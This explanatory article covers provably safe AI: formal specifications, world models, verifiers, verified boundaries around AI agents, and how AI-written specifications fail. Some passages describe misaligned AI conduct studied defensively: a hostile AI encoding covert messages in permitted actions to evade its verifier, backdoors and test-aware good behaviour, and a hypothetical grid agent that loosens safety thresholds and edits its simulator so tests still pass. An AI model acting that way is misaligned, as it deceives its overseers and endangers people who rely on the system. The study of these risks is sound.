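# Provably safe AI: formal specifications and verified interfaces around AI components

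## Basic ideas of specification, proof and interface

Provably safe AI is an approach to AI safety that relies on mathematical proof about what an AI system can do. Its proponents state in a mathematically exact language what must never happen, then prove that it cannot happen as long as stated assumptions hold. The techniques come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that engineers already use on computer chips, aircraft controllers and operating systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of such proposals. These proposals pair a statement of acceptable effects with a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings and prove the AI safe relative to that description.

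No one can yet prove that a large language model is harmless, so researchers often prove properties of the ordinary software around the model, through which its outputs reach the world.

### Tests and proofs

Suppose a function returns the absolute value of a whole number x. Its code has two branches, one that returns −x if x is negative and one that returns x otherwise. The programmer wants to know that the result is never negative.

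Testing the function on a few inputs, say 3, −3 and 0, shows only that the result is not negative for those three numbers. A proof covers every whole number by going through the branches. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, which is above zero. Otherwise it returns x, which is zero or more. These are the only two cases, so the result is never negative. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works through this same function. The programmer writes the property beside the code, and the tool either finds a proof or reports an error.

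Even careful testing can miss bugs. *seL4*, a paper on verifying the operating-system kernel of that name, gives a one-line program that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and y by x otherwise. Two tests (4 and 2, then 8 and 16) run every line and take every branch. The program still divides by zero and crashes when the inputs are 0 and −1, in either order. A person would easily spot this bug in one line of code, but not in ten thousand. Testing every input is impractical because two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion a second. Dijkstra (1972) wrote in *The Humble Programmer* that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

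Proofs can fail in a different way, by making assumptions that don't hold on the real machine. In the programming language Java, a standard integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart, so the absolute-value function returns it unchanged, as a negative number. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a change request for the Java library, calls this "surprising, but true" and adds a version that raises an error instead. A million random tests would have roughly one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad input. The two-branch proof also misses it, because its reasoning is valid for unlimited whole numbers but Java's integers have a limited range.

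The programmer Jon Bentley published a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, after proving it correct and testing it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that it contained a bug that went undetected for two decades. The program finds the middle of the list by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a list of about a billion items or more, the sum can become too large for the machine's integers and turn negative. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's own library, where it remained for about nine years. He concluded that proof, testing and code review are all needed and that none is enough alone.

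### The working vocabulary

A *formal specification* is a statement, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, of what a system must or must not do. For example, "the result is at least zero" is a weak specification of the absolute value of x, because a function that always returns 0 also satisfies it. Adding "and the result equals x or −x" rules out every function except the absolute value. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification was what people needed. No proof can settle whether the specification was what people needed.

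A *model* is the mathematical description that a proof is about. Unlimited whole numbers are one model of the numbers in a computer, but they were the wrong model for Bentley's program. The seL4 team used finite machine numbers in its model, and its proof rules out overflow errors in the kernel's arithmetic.

A *proof* is a chain of steps from the model to the specification, in which each step follows by a fixed rule. The two-branch argument is a short example. For long proofs, people rely on a *proof checker*, a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof.

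*Soundness* means that a method never approves something false. A sound verifier may fail to approve a correct absolute-value function, but it will never approve one that returns −x in both branches.

Most real programs have too many behaviours to describe one by one, so verifiers work on simplified models. A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model that includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* pictures the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. Testing covers a subset of the program's possible runs and can miss one that enters the zone, while a sound abstraction covers a superset. If the superset stays clear of the zone, so does the program. But a sound abstraction can raise false alarms, because the behaviours it adds may enter the zone even when the program never does. Suppose a program computes the absolute value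 of x by returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise, and x lies between −5 and 3. An abstraction that tracks only ranges and ignores which branch the program takes would put −x between −3 and 5, and so the result between −5 and 5. It would raise an alarm about negative results that never occur. An abstraction that also kept track of the branch would give 0 to 5 and raise no alarm.

*Refinement* is a proved relation between a detailed system and a simpler specification, in which every step of the system matches a step the specification permits. If a scheduler's specification lets any waiting program run next, code that always picks the longest-waiting program refines it. The seL4 team proved such a relation between a high-level description of its kernel and 8,700 lines of C. As a result, a large class of properties proved for the description also holds for the code.

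We can use proof to show that software refines its specification, because both have an exact mathematical meaning. A physical thing, such as a machine or a river, has no such meaning, so checking whether a model of it leaves anything out requires measurement.

A *contract* states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. Dafny's guide has a small function that returns x + y and x − y, with the guarantee that the first result is larger than x and the second smaller. Dafny rejects it because y might be negative. Once the programmer adds the assumption that y is above zero, the proof succeeds, but Dafny also requires a proof at every call that y is above zero.

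The last idea is the *trusted base*, which is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes in this base about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors), about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware. It also points out that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to check those by other means, though the proof leaves them far less to check.

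### Why a large neural network resists direct proof

The proof about absolute values was easy because somebody could write down what the function was for, and each line of code clearly served that purpose. It is harder to prove things about a large neural network, which has neither advantage.

Developers train a language model on examples and human ratings rather than building it to a written specification. The examples and ratings define what counts as a good answer only in the cases they contain, so they are closer to a test suite than to a specification.

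The network's parameters are exact numbers, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output is as well defined as −x. A reader can see from "if x is negative" which case the branch handles, but no single parameter among the network's billions has a stated meaning that links it to the requirement. The proof therefore cannot split into cases that a person would recognise, and the verifier has to run whole ranges of inputs through the arithmetic. Researchers do this for small networks and narrow numerical properties.

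The property itself can also be hard to specify. A chatbot outputs text, but whether that text is harmless depends on what happens to people afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world; the same dose of a medicine can help one patient and injure another. They also consider requiring that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This is also hard to specify, because the verifier would need a definition of belief in terms of the network's numbers. Song and colleagues report that researchers can sometimes find out what a model treats as true, but that in other cases they cannot, and honesty then has no operational definition.

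Song and colleagues conclude that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under its stated assumptions but cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. They say it could cover things such as AI-written code, the software scaffolding around a model and the measures that contain the model.

### Proving the boundary instead

Contracts offer a way around the problem. When Dafny's verifier checks code that calls a method (Dafny's term for an ordinary procedure), it uses only the method's contract and ignores its body. The proof about the caller therefore holds for every body that meets the contract. If the contract guarantees only the type of the answer, the proof holds for any body that returns that type, including a neural network that no one understands.

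*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this. It models the AI as a procedure without a body, which may return any value of a type called Action. That type is the AI's *interface*, the fixed set of typed inputs and outputs through which a component can affect everything else.

Suppose an AI agent can only request files by location, and a short program sits between the agent and the disk. If the location is inside the agent's own folder, the program reads the file; if not, it does nothing. The requirement is that the agent can never access a file outside the folder. The proof has two cases, much like the one about absolute values, and neither depends on the AI, so the result holds whether the requests come from a careful model, a hostile one or a random number generator. Moon and Varshney proved similar requirements for PocketFlow, a very small software framework for building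 AI agents. They showed that the agent reads only inside its workspace, uses only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. They compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

The AI, its training and its prompts are then outside the trusted base, but the test for whether a location is inside the folder is still part of it. That test must handle "..", which means "one level up", because a location can begin with the folder's name and still lead outside it. Every effect the agent can have must also pass through the interface. If a bug elsewhere in the computer gives the agent another way to reach the disk, it can read files outside the folder even though the theorem remains true.

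The interface must also be narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", proving that only permitted actions get through achieves very little. Some requirements cannot be checked at the interface, however narrow it is. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and non-deception because those depend on what the AI's words mean.

### What exactly gets verified

Claims that an AI system is "verified" can refer to quite different objects.

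Engineers can prove properties of the boundary around the AI, as with the file-reading program. They do the proof once, before anyone uses the system, and it covers every action the AI could request. The proof still holds if they replace the model, as long as the interface stays the same.

Researchers can also verify the AI component itself. The result then applies to one particular network. For instance, it may show that no small change to an image within a given range alters the label, or that the probability of a badly formatted answer stays under some bound. Such a result can cover properties of the output that a proof about the boundary does not. But retraining changes the network's parameters, so the verifier has to run again. Statistical bounds also hold only for the kind of inputs that the researchers specified.

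The remaining option is to check each action when the AI proposes it. This requires no proof about the AI or about actions it never proposes. A checker blocks the action unless it complies with a rule or comes with a proof that it is safe. Moon and Varshney distinguish their boundary proof, which verifies the layer containing the AI, from work that verifies something next to the AI. Their examples of such work include AgentSpec's runtime monitors and CaMeL, an interpreter that controls how information flows. The checker is itself a program that could be wrong, so a careful design also proves something about the checker, which is again a boundary proof.

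### Requirements on outputs and on outcomes

The file-reading program's requirements concern only the AI's requests and the program's responses, but many of the requirements that people care about concern what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the relevant part of the world, a verifier can establish how outputs relate to inputs but not how outcomes relate to them.

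Suppose an AI controls the inflow of a water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. A one-line check can enforce a requirement on the AI's outputs, such as "never request more than 2 litres per second". Checking the size of the request cannot alone enforce a requirement on outcomes, such as "the tank never overflows", because the water level also depends on the drain. Suppose engineers measure the drain and find that it removes between 0.5 and 1 litre every second. They represent this in the world model as *nondeterminism*, which means that any value in the range is possible, the model gives no probabilities, and the proof must cover every value. If the tank now holds h litres and the AI requests u litres for the next second, the tank will hold at most h + u − 0.5 litres at the end of that second. A guard can therefore prevent an overflow in that second by allowing the request only when h +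 u − 0.5 is at most 100, and closing the valve otherwise. Repeating this check every second keeps the tank from ever overflowing, whatever the AI requests.

The proof is as solid as the one about absolute values and has the same weakness. The figure of 0.5 came from measurement, so the trusted base now includes the world model and the sensor that reports h. If leaves block the drain, the guard will keep approving an inflow of half a litre a second even when the tank is full.

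## How a world model, a safety specification and a verifier work together

The guard on the water tank is a very small guaranteed safe AI system. It has a requirement, a description of how the water behaves and a check that relates the two. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want developers to build safety-critical AI systems with the same three parts.

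"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce this guarantee: a world model, a *safety specification* that formally sets out which effects of the AI are acceptable, and a *verifier* that establishes that the AI meets the specification relative to the model.

The definition also sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible futures rather than too few, as a sound abstraction does. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, at best a proof that the system never violates the specification or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does. The definition also accepts an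 estimate that would converge on the right bound given enough computing time. This is much weaker because nobody can trust the estimate at any particular moment, as Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the definition, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Engineers need the world model before they can write the specification, because the specification uses the model's terms. "The tank never overflows" has an exact meaning only if the model includes a water level. The verifier uses the model to check either the AI's whole *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) or a single proposed action against the specification. It returns a verdict, preferably with a proof that others can check. In operation, the AI receives observations and proposes actions, which take effect only if the verifier approves them. The world model is separate from any internal model the AI has of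 the world, as Ammann stresses in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the paper.

### A tank that holds 100 units

With rounder numbers, the tank from the earlier example holds 100 units. The AI chooses the inflow each minute, and the drain removes between 2 and 5 units a minute. The level is now 95.

If the level is h and the inflow is u, the level one minute later is between h + u − 5 and h + u − 2. As before, only the top of the range matters, so the verifier accepts an inflow when h + u − 2 is at most 100.

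If the AI proposes an inflow of 7, the level could end up anywhere between 97 and 100, so the verifier accepts the proposal. If the AI proposes 8, the range is 98 to 101, so the verifier rejects it. An inflow of 8 would be safe if the drain removed at least 3 units, but the verifier has to allow for the smallest amount the drain might remove.

Checking one minute at a time is enough here because there is always a safe action. Even if the tank is full, closing the valve brings the level down to 98 or less. A verifier for a car has to check further ahead, because accelerating for one more second may not cause a crash during that second but can make one unavoidable in the next.

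Suppose something blocks the drain just after the verifier has accepted the inflow of 7. The outflow is 0, the total comes to 102, and 2 units spill. The proof was correct but relied on a false assumption about the drain. The level sensor doesn't reveal the fault, because a full tank reads 100, which is within the predicted range.

The engineers could allow for blockages by widening the model's outflow range to between 0 and 5 units. The verifier would then accept an inflow of no more than 5 units at a level of 95. But the model would still assume that no rain gets in and nobody adds water with a hose. Each time the engineers widen the model, the guarantee covers more situations, but the verifier permits the AI fewer actions. If the model allowed for enough rain, the verifier could not approve any inflow, and closing the valve would no longer be enough to prevent an overflow.

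### The guarantee as a formula

Let W be the set of world models that the engineers consider possible, and let ε be the highest risk they will accept. The guarantee is then:

For every m in W, P_m(violation) ≤ ε

Here P_m(violation) is the probability that the system violates the specification if m is the true description of the world. For the tank, each m is one possible outflow between 2 and 5. The outflow determines whether a violation occurs, so each probability is 0 or 1, and the engineers can set ε to 0. With an inflow of 7, the probability is 0 for every outflow in the set. With an inflow of 8, it is 1 for every outflow below 3.

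The formula treats two kinds of uncertainty separately. The probability covers events with known odds, such as the failure of a well-tested valve. The words "for every" express nondeterminism, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown.

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition that arranges these components differently. Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so the "for every" is part of the model. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number lies in "some permissible set". This definition gives the formula above when the number is the highest probability of a violation that the model allows and the permissible set runs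 from 0 to ε.

The two versions differ in what the drain may do. If W contains one model for each outflow, the drain removes the same amount every minute, but the engineers don't know how much. The appendix allows a new choice at every step, so the drain can remove 2 units in one minute and 5 in the next. This covers varying outflows as well as all the constant ones, and seems to describe a real drain better. However, the appendix is looser about the verifier. The formula requires a sound verifier, because one that only estimates the number might approve a system whose true risk is above ε.

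Neither version covers a world that is missing from the set, such as one with a blocked pipe. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest how to account for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most δ per step, a policy that provably meets the specification will meet it in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^n. Suppose δ is one in a million per minute. The tank's guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 99.8% for a day, but only 59% for a year. Somebody has to estimate δ from experience with pipes, because the proof cannot supply it.

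### How the AI can remain a black box

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. In the tank example, the verifier checks only a single number, so it makes no difference whether a neural network or a pair of dice produced it. The same reasoning applies to the program that restricted an agent's access to files.

The definition allows the verifier to check individual outputs or to approve a whole policy in advance. Approving a whole policy makes it harder to keep the AI a black box, because the verifier must reason about every action the policy could choose. For a large neural network, this brings back the difficulties of proving things about its parameters. Only checks on individual outputs avoid this problem entirely. Ammann largely agrees with critics that the parameters of large models are intractable to reason about, but replies that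 the approach doesn't try to make guarantees about them.

The AI can still choose among the actions that the verifier accepts. At a level of 95, every whole-number inflow from 0 to 7 passes the check. A choice among eight options carries three bits, so a hostile AI could send a coded message to anyone watching the valve, at three bits a minute, without breaking the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which limits it to sending one bit per answer. Few tasks have a single correct answer, though, and a commenter on her article asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. The tank task would qualify only if the engineers also specified which of the eight inflows was best.

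### Why testing alone is not enough

AI developers mostly rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, including *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. Red teams miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. And a model might recognise the test environment and behave well only there.

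Even an honest test provides only limited evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing that test. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest they might, the earlier test is weak evidence of how safe the car will be in the changed traffic. A powerful AI would also change the conditions in which it operates.

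Theory can help engineers establish safety beyond what they can test. According to the paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Theory can also predict rare failures. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, engineers can calculate that both will miss it once in a million times, without running a million trials. But the failures may not be independent, since thick fog could blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

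I think the argument against relying on tests alone succeeds, but it does not show that a model-based guarantee escapes the same weakness.

The engineers got the tank's minimum outflow of 2 from measurements, and a blocked pipe would invalidate a long record of successful tests just as it invalidates the proof. But the model includes the explicit assumption that the drain removes at least 2 units a minute, which an inspector can question and a sensor can check. A record of ten thousand minutes without an overflow doesn't show what to monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues still want testing, as one part of a wider portfolio.

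### Earlier proposals and what they verify

Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. Their 2024 paper grew out of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023. Co-author Ben Goldhaber recalls on The Cognitive Revolution that several of the researchers realised there how similar their separate plans had become. Those plans differ mainly in what they would verify.

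The oldest approach applies ordinary formal verification to a whole system that contains a learned component. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) starts from a system S, an environment E and a property Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and, if it does not, usually gives a counterexample. The paper recommends specifying what the whole system does and leaving the learned component unspecified, because it is easy to state that a car must keep a minimum distance from other objects but very hard to state what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the same relation as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M has the property P in the environment E.

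*A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020) is about *autoformalizing* mathematical text, which means training an AI to translate it from ordinary language into statements that a machine can verify. Autoformalization doesn't guarantee anything about an AI's effects on the world, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to use it to train the systems that would write the verifier's proofs.

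*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most sweeping plan, which is to verify the software and hardware that society runs on. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached, and secure hardware would run only that code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the code will generally not be a neural network. Any AI that remains inscrutable would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. The tank's proof falls well short of that standard because a blocked pipe is physically possible.

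Dalrymple's own plan is to verify how an AI agent behaves in one application. He posted an early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022 and later turned the idea into a programme funded by ARIA, a British government agency. ARIA (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a given task, such as balancing an electricity grid.

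In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes checking each action against many competing hypotheses about the world. He would train a neural network to estimate how probable each hypothesis is, given the available data. The system rejects an action if it finds any hypothesis for which the joint probability that the hypothesis is true and the action causes harm exceeds a threshold. Suppose the network gives a 1% probability to the pipe being blocked, and the threshold is 0.5%. A blocked pipe would make an overflow certain at an inflow of 7, so the joint probability is 1% and the system rejects that inflow. This design can catch the failure that the tank's verifier missed, but only if the network's hypotheses include a blocked pipe. Bengio calls missing hypotheses the "really serious danger". More computing power should make the estimates converge on a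 true bound, but until then they may be both confident and wrong.

### Solving the problem or moving it

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers now have to show that the world model matches the world, instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

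In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the gap between checking software and proving a physical outcome. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check the lander's software for bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

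Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong, but they argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world and that they at least write theirs down. They also point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A model of an AI's surroundings could likewise be far easier to understand than the AI. Ammann adds that the model can be imprecise as long as it is correct. For the tank, engineers have to justify one number and inspect one pipe, which is much easier than interpreting a neural network.

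How much smaller the problem gets depends on the application. To translate programs from one language to another, one of the paper's examples, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Medical diagnosis, another example, needs a model of the human body.

DNA synthesis is another case in which a hard question can move outside the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds responded that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark meant a proof that the machine makes only sequences on a permitted list, which a biosafety board might draw up. This is far more realistic to prove, but it leaves the board to determine which sequences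 are harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every route an attacker could take, and the attacker needs to understand only one that works. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret, so a verifier couldn't use it.

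Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring the system while it runs, but he thinks the plan to do so contradicts the claim of a guarantee, because monitoring is "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they have one. Monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional. But the tank's guarantee depends on the drain removing at least 2 units a minute, and a flow meter on the drain would check that rate, which is the one assumption the proof needed.

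## Turning human requirements into a formal specification

The verifier takes the safety specification as given, so any mistake in it carries over into the guarantee. No sensor can detect such a mistake the way a flow meter can detect a failed drain.

### From a sentence to a formula and back

Suppose the owner of the water tank asks that it "must not overflow". To turn this into a formula, the engineers have to choose a quantity to restrict. The obvious one is the water level h, which should never exceed 100. But a full tank holds 100 units however much water runs over the rim, so h stays at 100 even during a flood. The engineers need a different quantity, such as the amount s that spills each minute. They can then write:

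G (s = 0)

This formula is written in *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. G stands for "at every moment from now on", so the formula means "in every minute from now on, the amount of water spilled is zero."

The owner may be willing to accept a small risk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic, which can limit the probability of an event:

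P≤0.001 [ F≤525600 (s > 0) ]

F stands for "at some moment", and the number attached to it is a time limit, here the 525,600 minutes in a year. The formula means that the probability of any water spilling within the next year is at most one in a thousand. The owner never mentioned either number, so somebody has to choose both, and she has to agree to them.

The owner may not be able to read the formulas, so the engineers describe cases and ask her to judge them. Suppose the tank is full, the valve is closed, and rain adds more water than the drain removes. The spill violates G (s = 0). If the owner cares only about spills the AI causes, the engineers have to rewrite the formula. If any spill would ruin her floor, the formula can stay, but the world model has to include rain. The engineers should also ask about an empty tank, which satisfies both formulas but which she may not want at all.

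*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named for the task of translating what a user means into specifications that a machine can check. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and another expects [1, 3, 4]. For the second user, Lahiri writes two conditions: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the output. These conditions correctly rule out [1, 2, 3, 4]. However, they accept [1, 1, 3, 4] because neither limits how often a number appears in the output, so even an expert's short specification can fail to capture what the user meant.

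### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no safety specification.
- Level 1: human judges evaluate the system by their intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: people write the specification in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
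- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula at the top, but neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts in it.
- Level 5: AI puts the specification together from parts, and humans audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive safety properties, which takes substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

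The tank's formulas are at level 3, as are many specifications that engineers routinely write for robots and medical devices.

Level 4 is meant for concepts such as harm, which people recognise but struggle to define. The specification might be G ¬harm(x), or "at every moment, the situation x is not harmful". The predicate harm is a *learned predicate*, a neural network trained on labelled cases to take a description of a situation and return yes or no. The logic is exact, but a proof can establish only that the network would never return yes. If the network wrongly returns no for an unusual situation, that situation counts as safe in the proof. A capable AI searching for actions that pass the check may well find such situations.

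### Proved but wrong

A specification is *vacuous* if every program satisfies it. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts for two forms of vacuity: an assumption that no input meets, and a guarantee that every output meets, also called a *tautology*. "The level never exceeds 100" is also vacuous, because it holds whatever the AI does.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of an impossible assumption from *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. The input was the deliberately wrong step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). A system called Kimina translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

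A specification can also repeat a bug in the program instead of stating what the program should do. Suppose a faulty absolute-value function always returns −x, and an AI reads the code and writes the guarantee "the result equals −x". The proof succeeds, so the faulty function counts as verified. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such specifications "misled".

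Other specifications leave out a requirement. One task in *VerusEval* is a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. An AI-written contract required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract accepts [9].

The most dangerous mistake may be to specify a *proxy*, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then modifies the simulator so that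 the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores from safety specifications, which offers partial protection. A system can then satisfy the specification completely and gain nothing by doing more. For example, if the target is "at most two outages a year" rather than "as few outages as possible", a system that has met it gains nothing from finding another trick to lower the count. But an agent that cannot meet the target honestly still has a reason to loosen the thresholds.

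### Checking a specification

The verifier can detect some vacuous contracts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues use it to try to prove that no input meets the assumption, or that every output meets the guarantee. If either proof succeeds, the contract places no constraint on the component.

Engineers use *mutation* to find specifications that are too loose. They deliberately break the program and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. For example, the specification "the result is at least zero" would still hold if the absolute-value function were changed to always return 0.

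Lahiri tests a specification by mutating outputs instead of programs, so the check works before any code is written. The specification should accept a known correct output and reject an altered one. He applied this check to a specification from GPT-4 for finding the common elements of two arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it only required that every element of the result be in both arrays and that none repeat, so an empty list always satisfied it. It should also have required the result to include every element found in both arrays. Across the full evaluation, the automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed.

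Specifications can be too strict as well as too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both faults with binary search. One specification is too strict because it rejects sorted lists with repeated items, and another is too loose because it accepts any position of the item when the task asks for the leftmost. To find such errors automatically, Agarwal and colleagues turn specifications into runnable code and try them on test cases from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. These include "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs, which exposed errors that the official tests missed. An AI judge that assessed the specifications missed 26% of the failures that this testing caught.

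Only the user can settle what the user meant, and a question about a concrete example is easier to answer than a formula is to check. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For example, if a user asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, and rejects [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the user has settled that the result should contain no repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small, used benchmark problems and tested judgements about code rather than formulas.

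Another check is to translate the formula back into plain language, ideally without looking at the original request, and ask the user to compare the translation with the request. This can reveal a missing clause, but it can also miss a flawed formula that sounds right in English. For example, the owner of a water tank would probably approve "the water level never exceeds 100" even if the formula were flawed.

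An AI translator may also correct a mistake in the source text without mentioning it. *FaithformBench* measured this "silent correction" in translation from ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The rate was high in all four systems fine-tuned for the task and significantly lower in general-purpose models. Silent correction when translating a formal specification back into ordinary language would hide the errors that the user is looking for.

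### How often AI-written specifications match intent

AI-written specifications can be useful. Lahiri reports that AI-written postconditions (guarantees about a function's output) caught one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark of large Java projects. But catching some bugs requires much less of a specification than capturing everything the user meant.

Agarwal and colleagues tested models against that higher standard on 581 contest problems, with specifications for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8% of the tasks. Other leading models solved between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open-source models at most 25.5%. The models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve in code. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because they fell steadily as the researchers added tests.

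Wang, Jiang and colleagues examined 13,716 AI-written files, each containing a program, a contract and a proof. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed checks for vacuity, behaviour on test cases and agreement with a reference contract. Some of the rest may be correct, because the comparison fails whenever the verifier cannot find a proof, and the reference contract may itself be wrong. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious reference contracts out of 762 and judged that 36 probably had defects. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

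A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and their requirements, without revealing that the programs were wrong. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or 7%, the incorrect program passed verification. In 111 of these cases the model had written the bug into the specification, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak to expose it.

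GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, wrote syntactically valid specifications far more often than GPT-5.4-mini (81% against 54%), but wrote faithful ones at almost the same rate (26% against 25%). The 26% may be too low, because the researchers could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications and counted them as failures. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models have since appeared.

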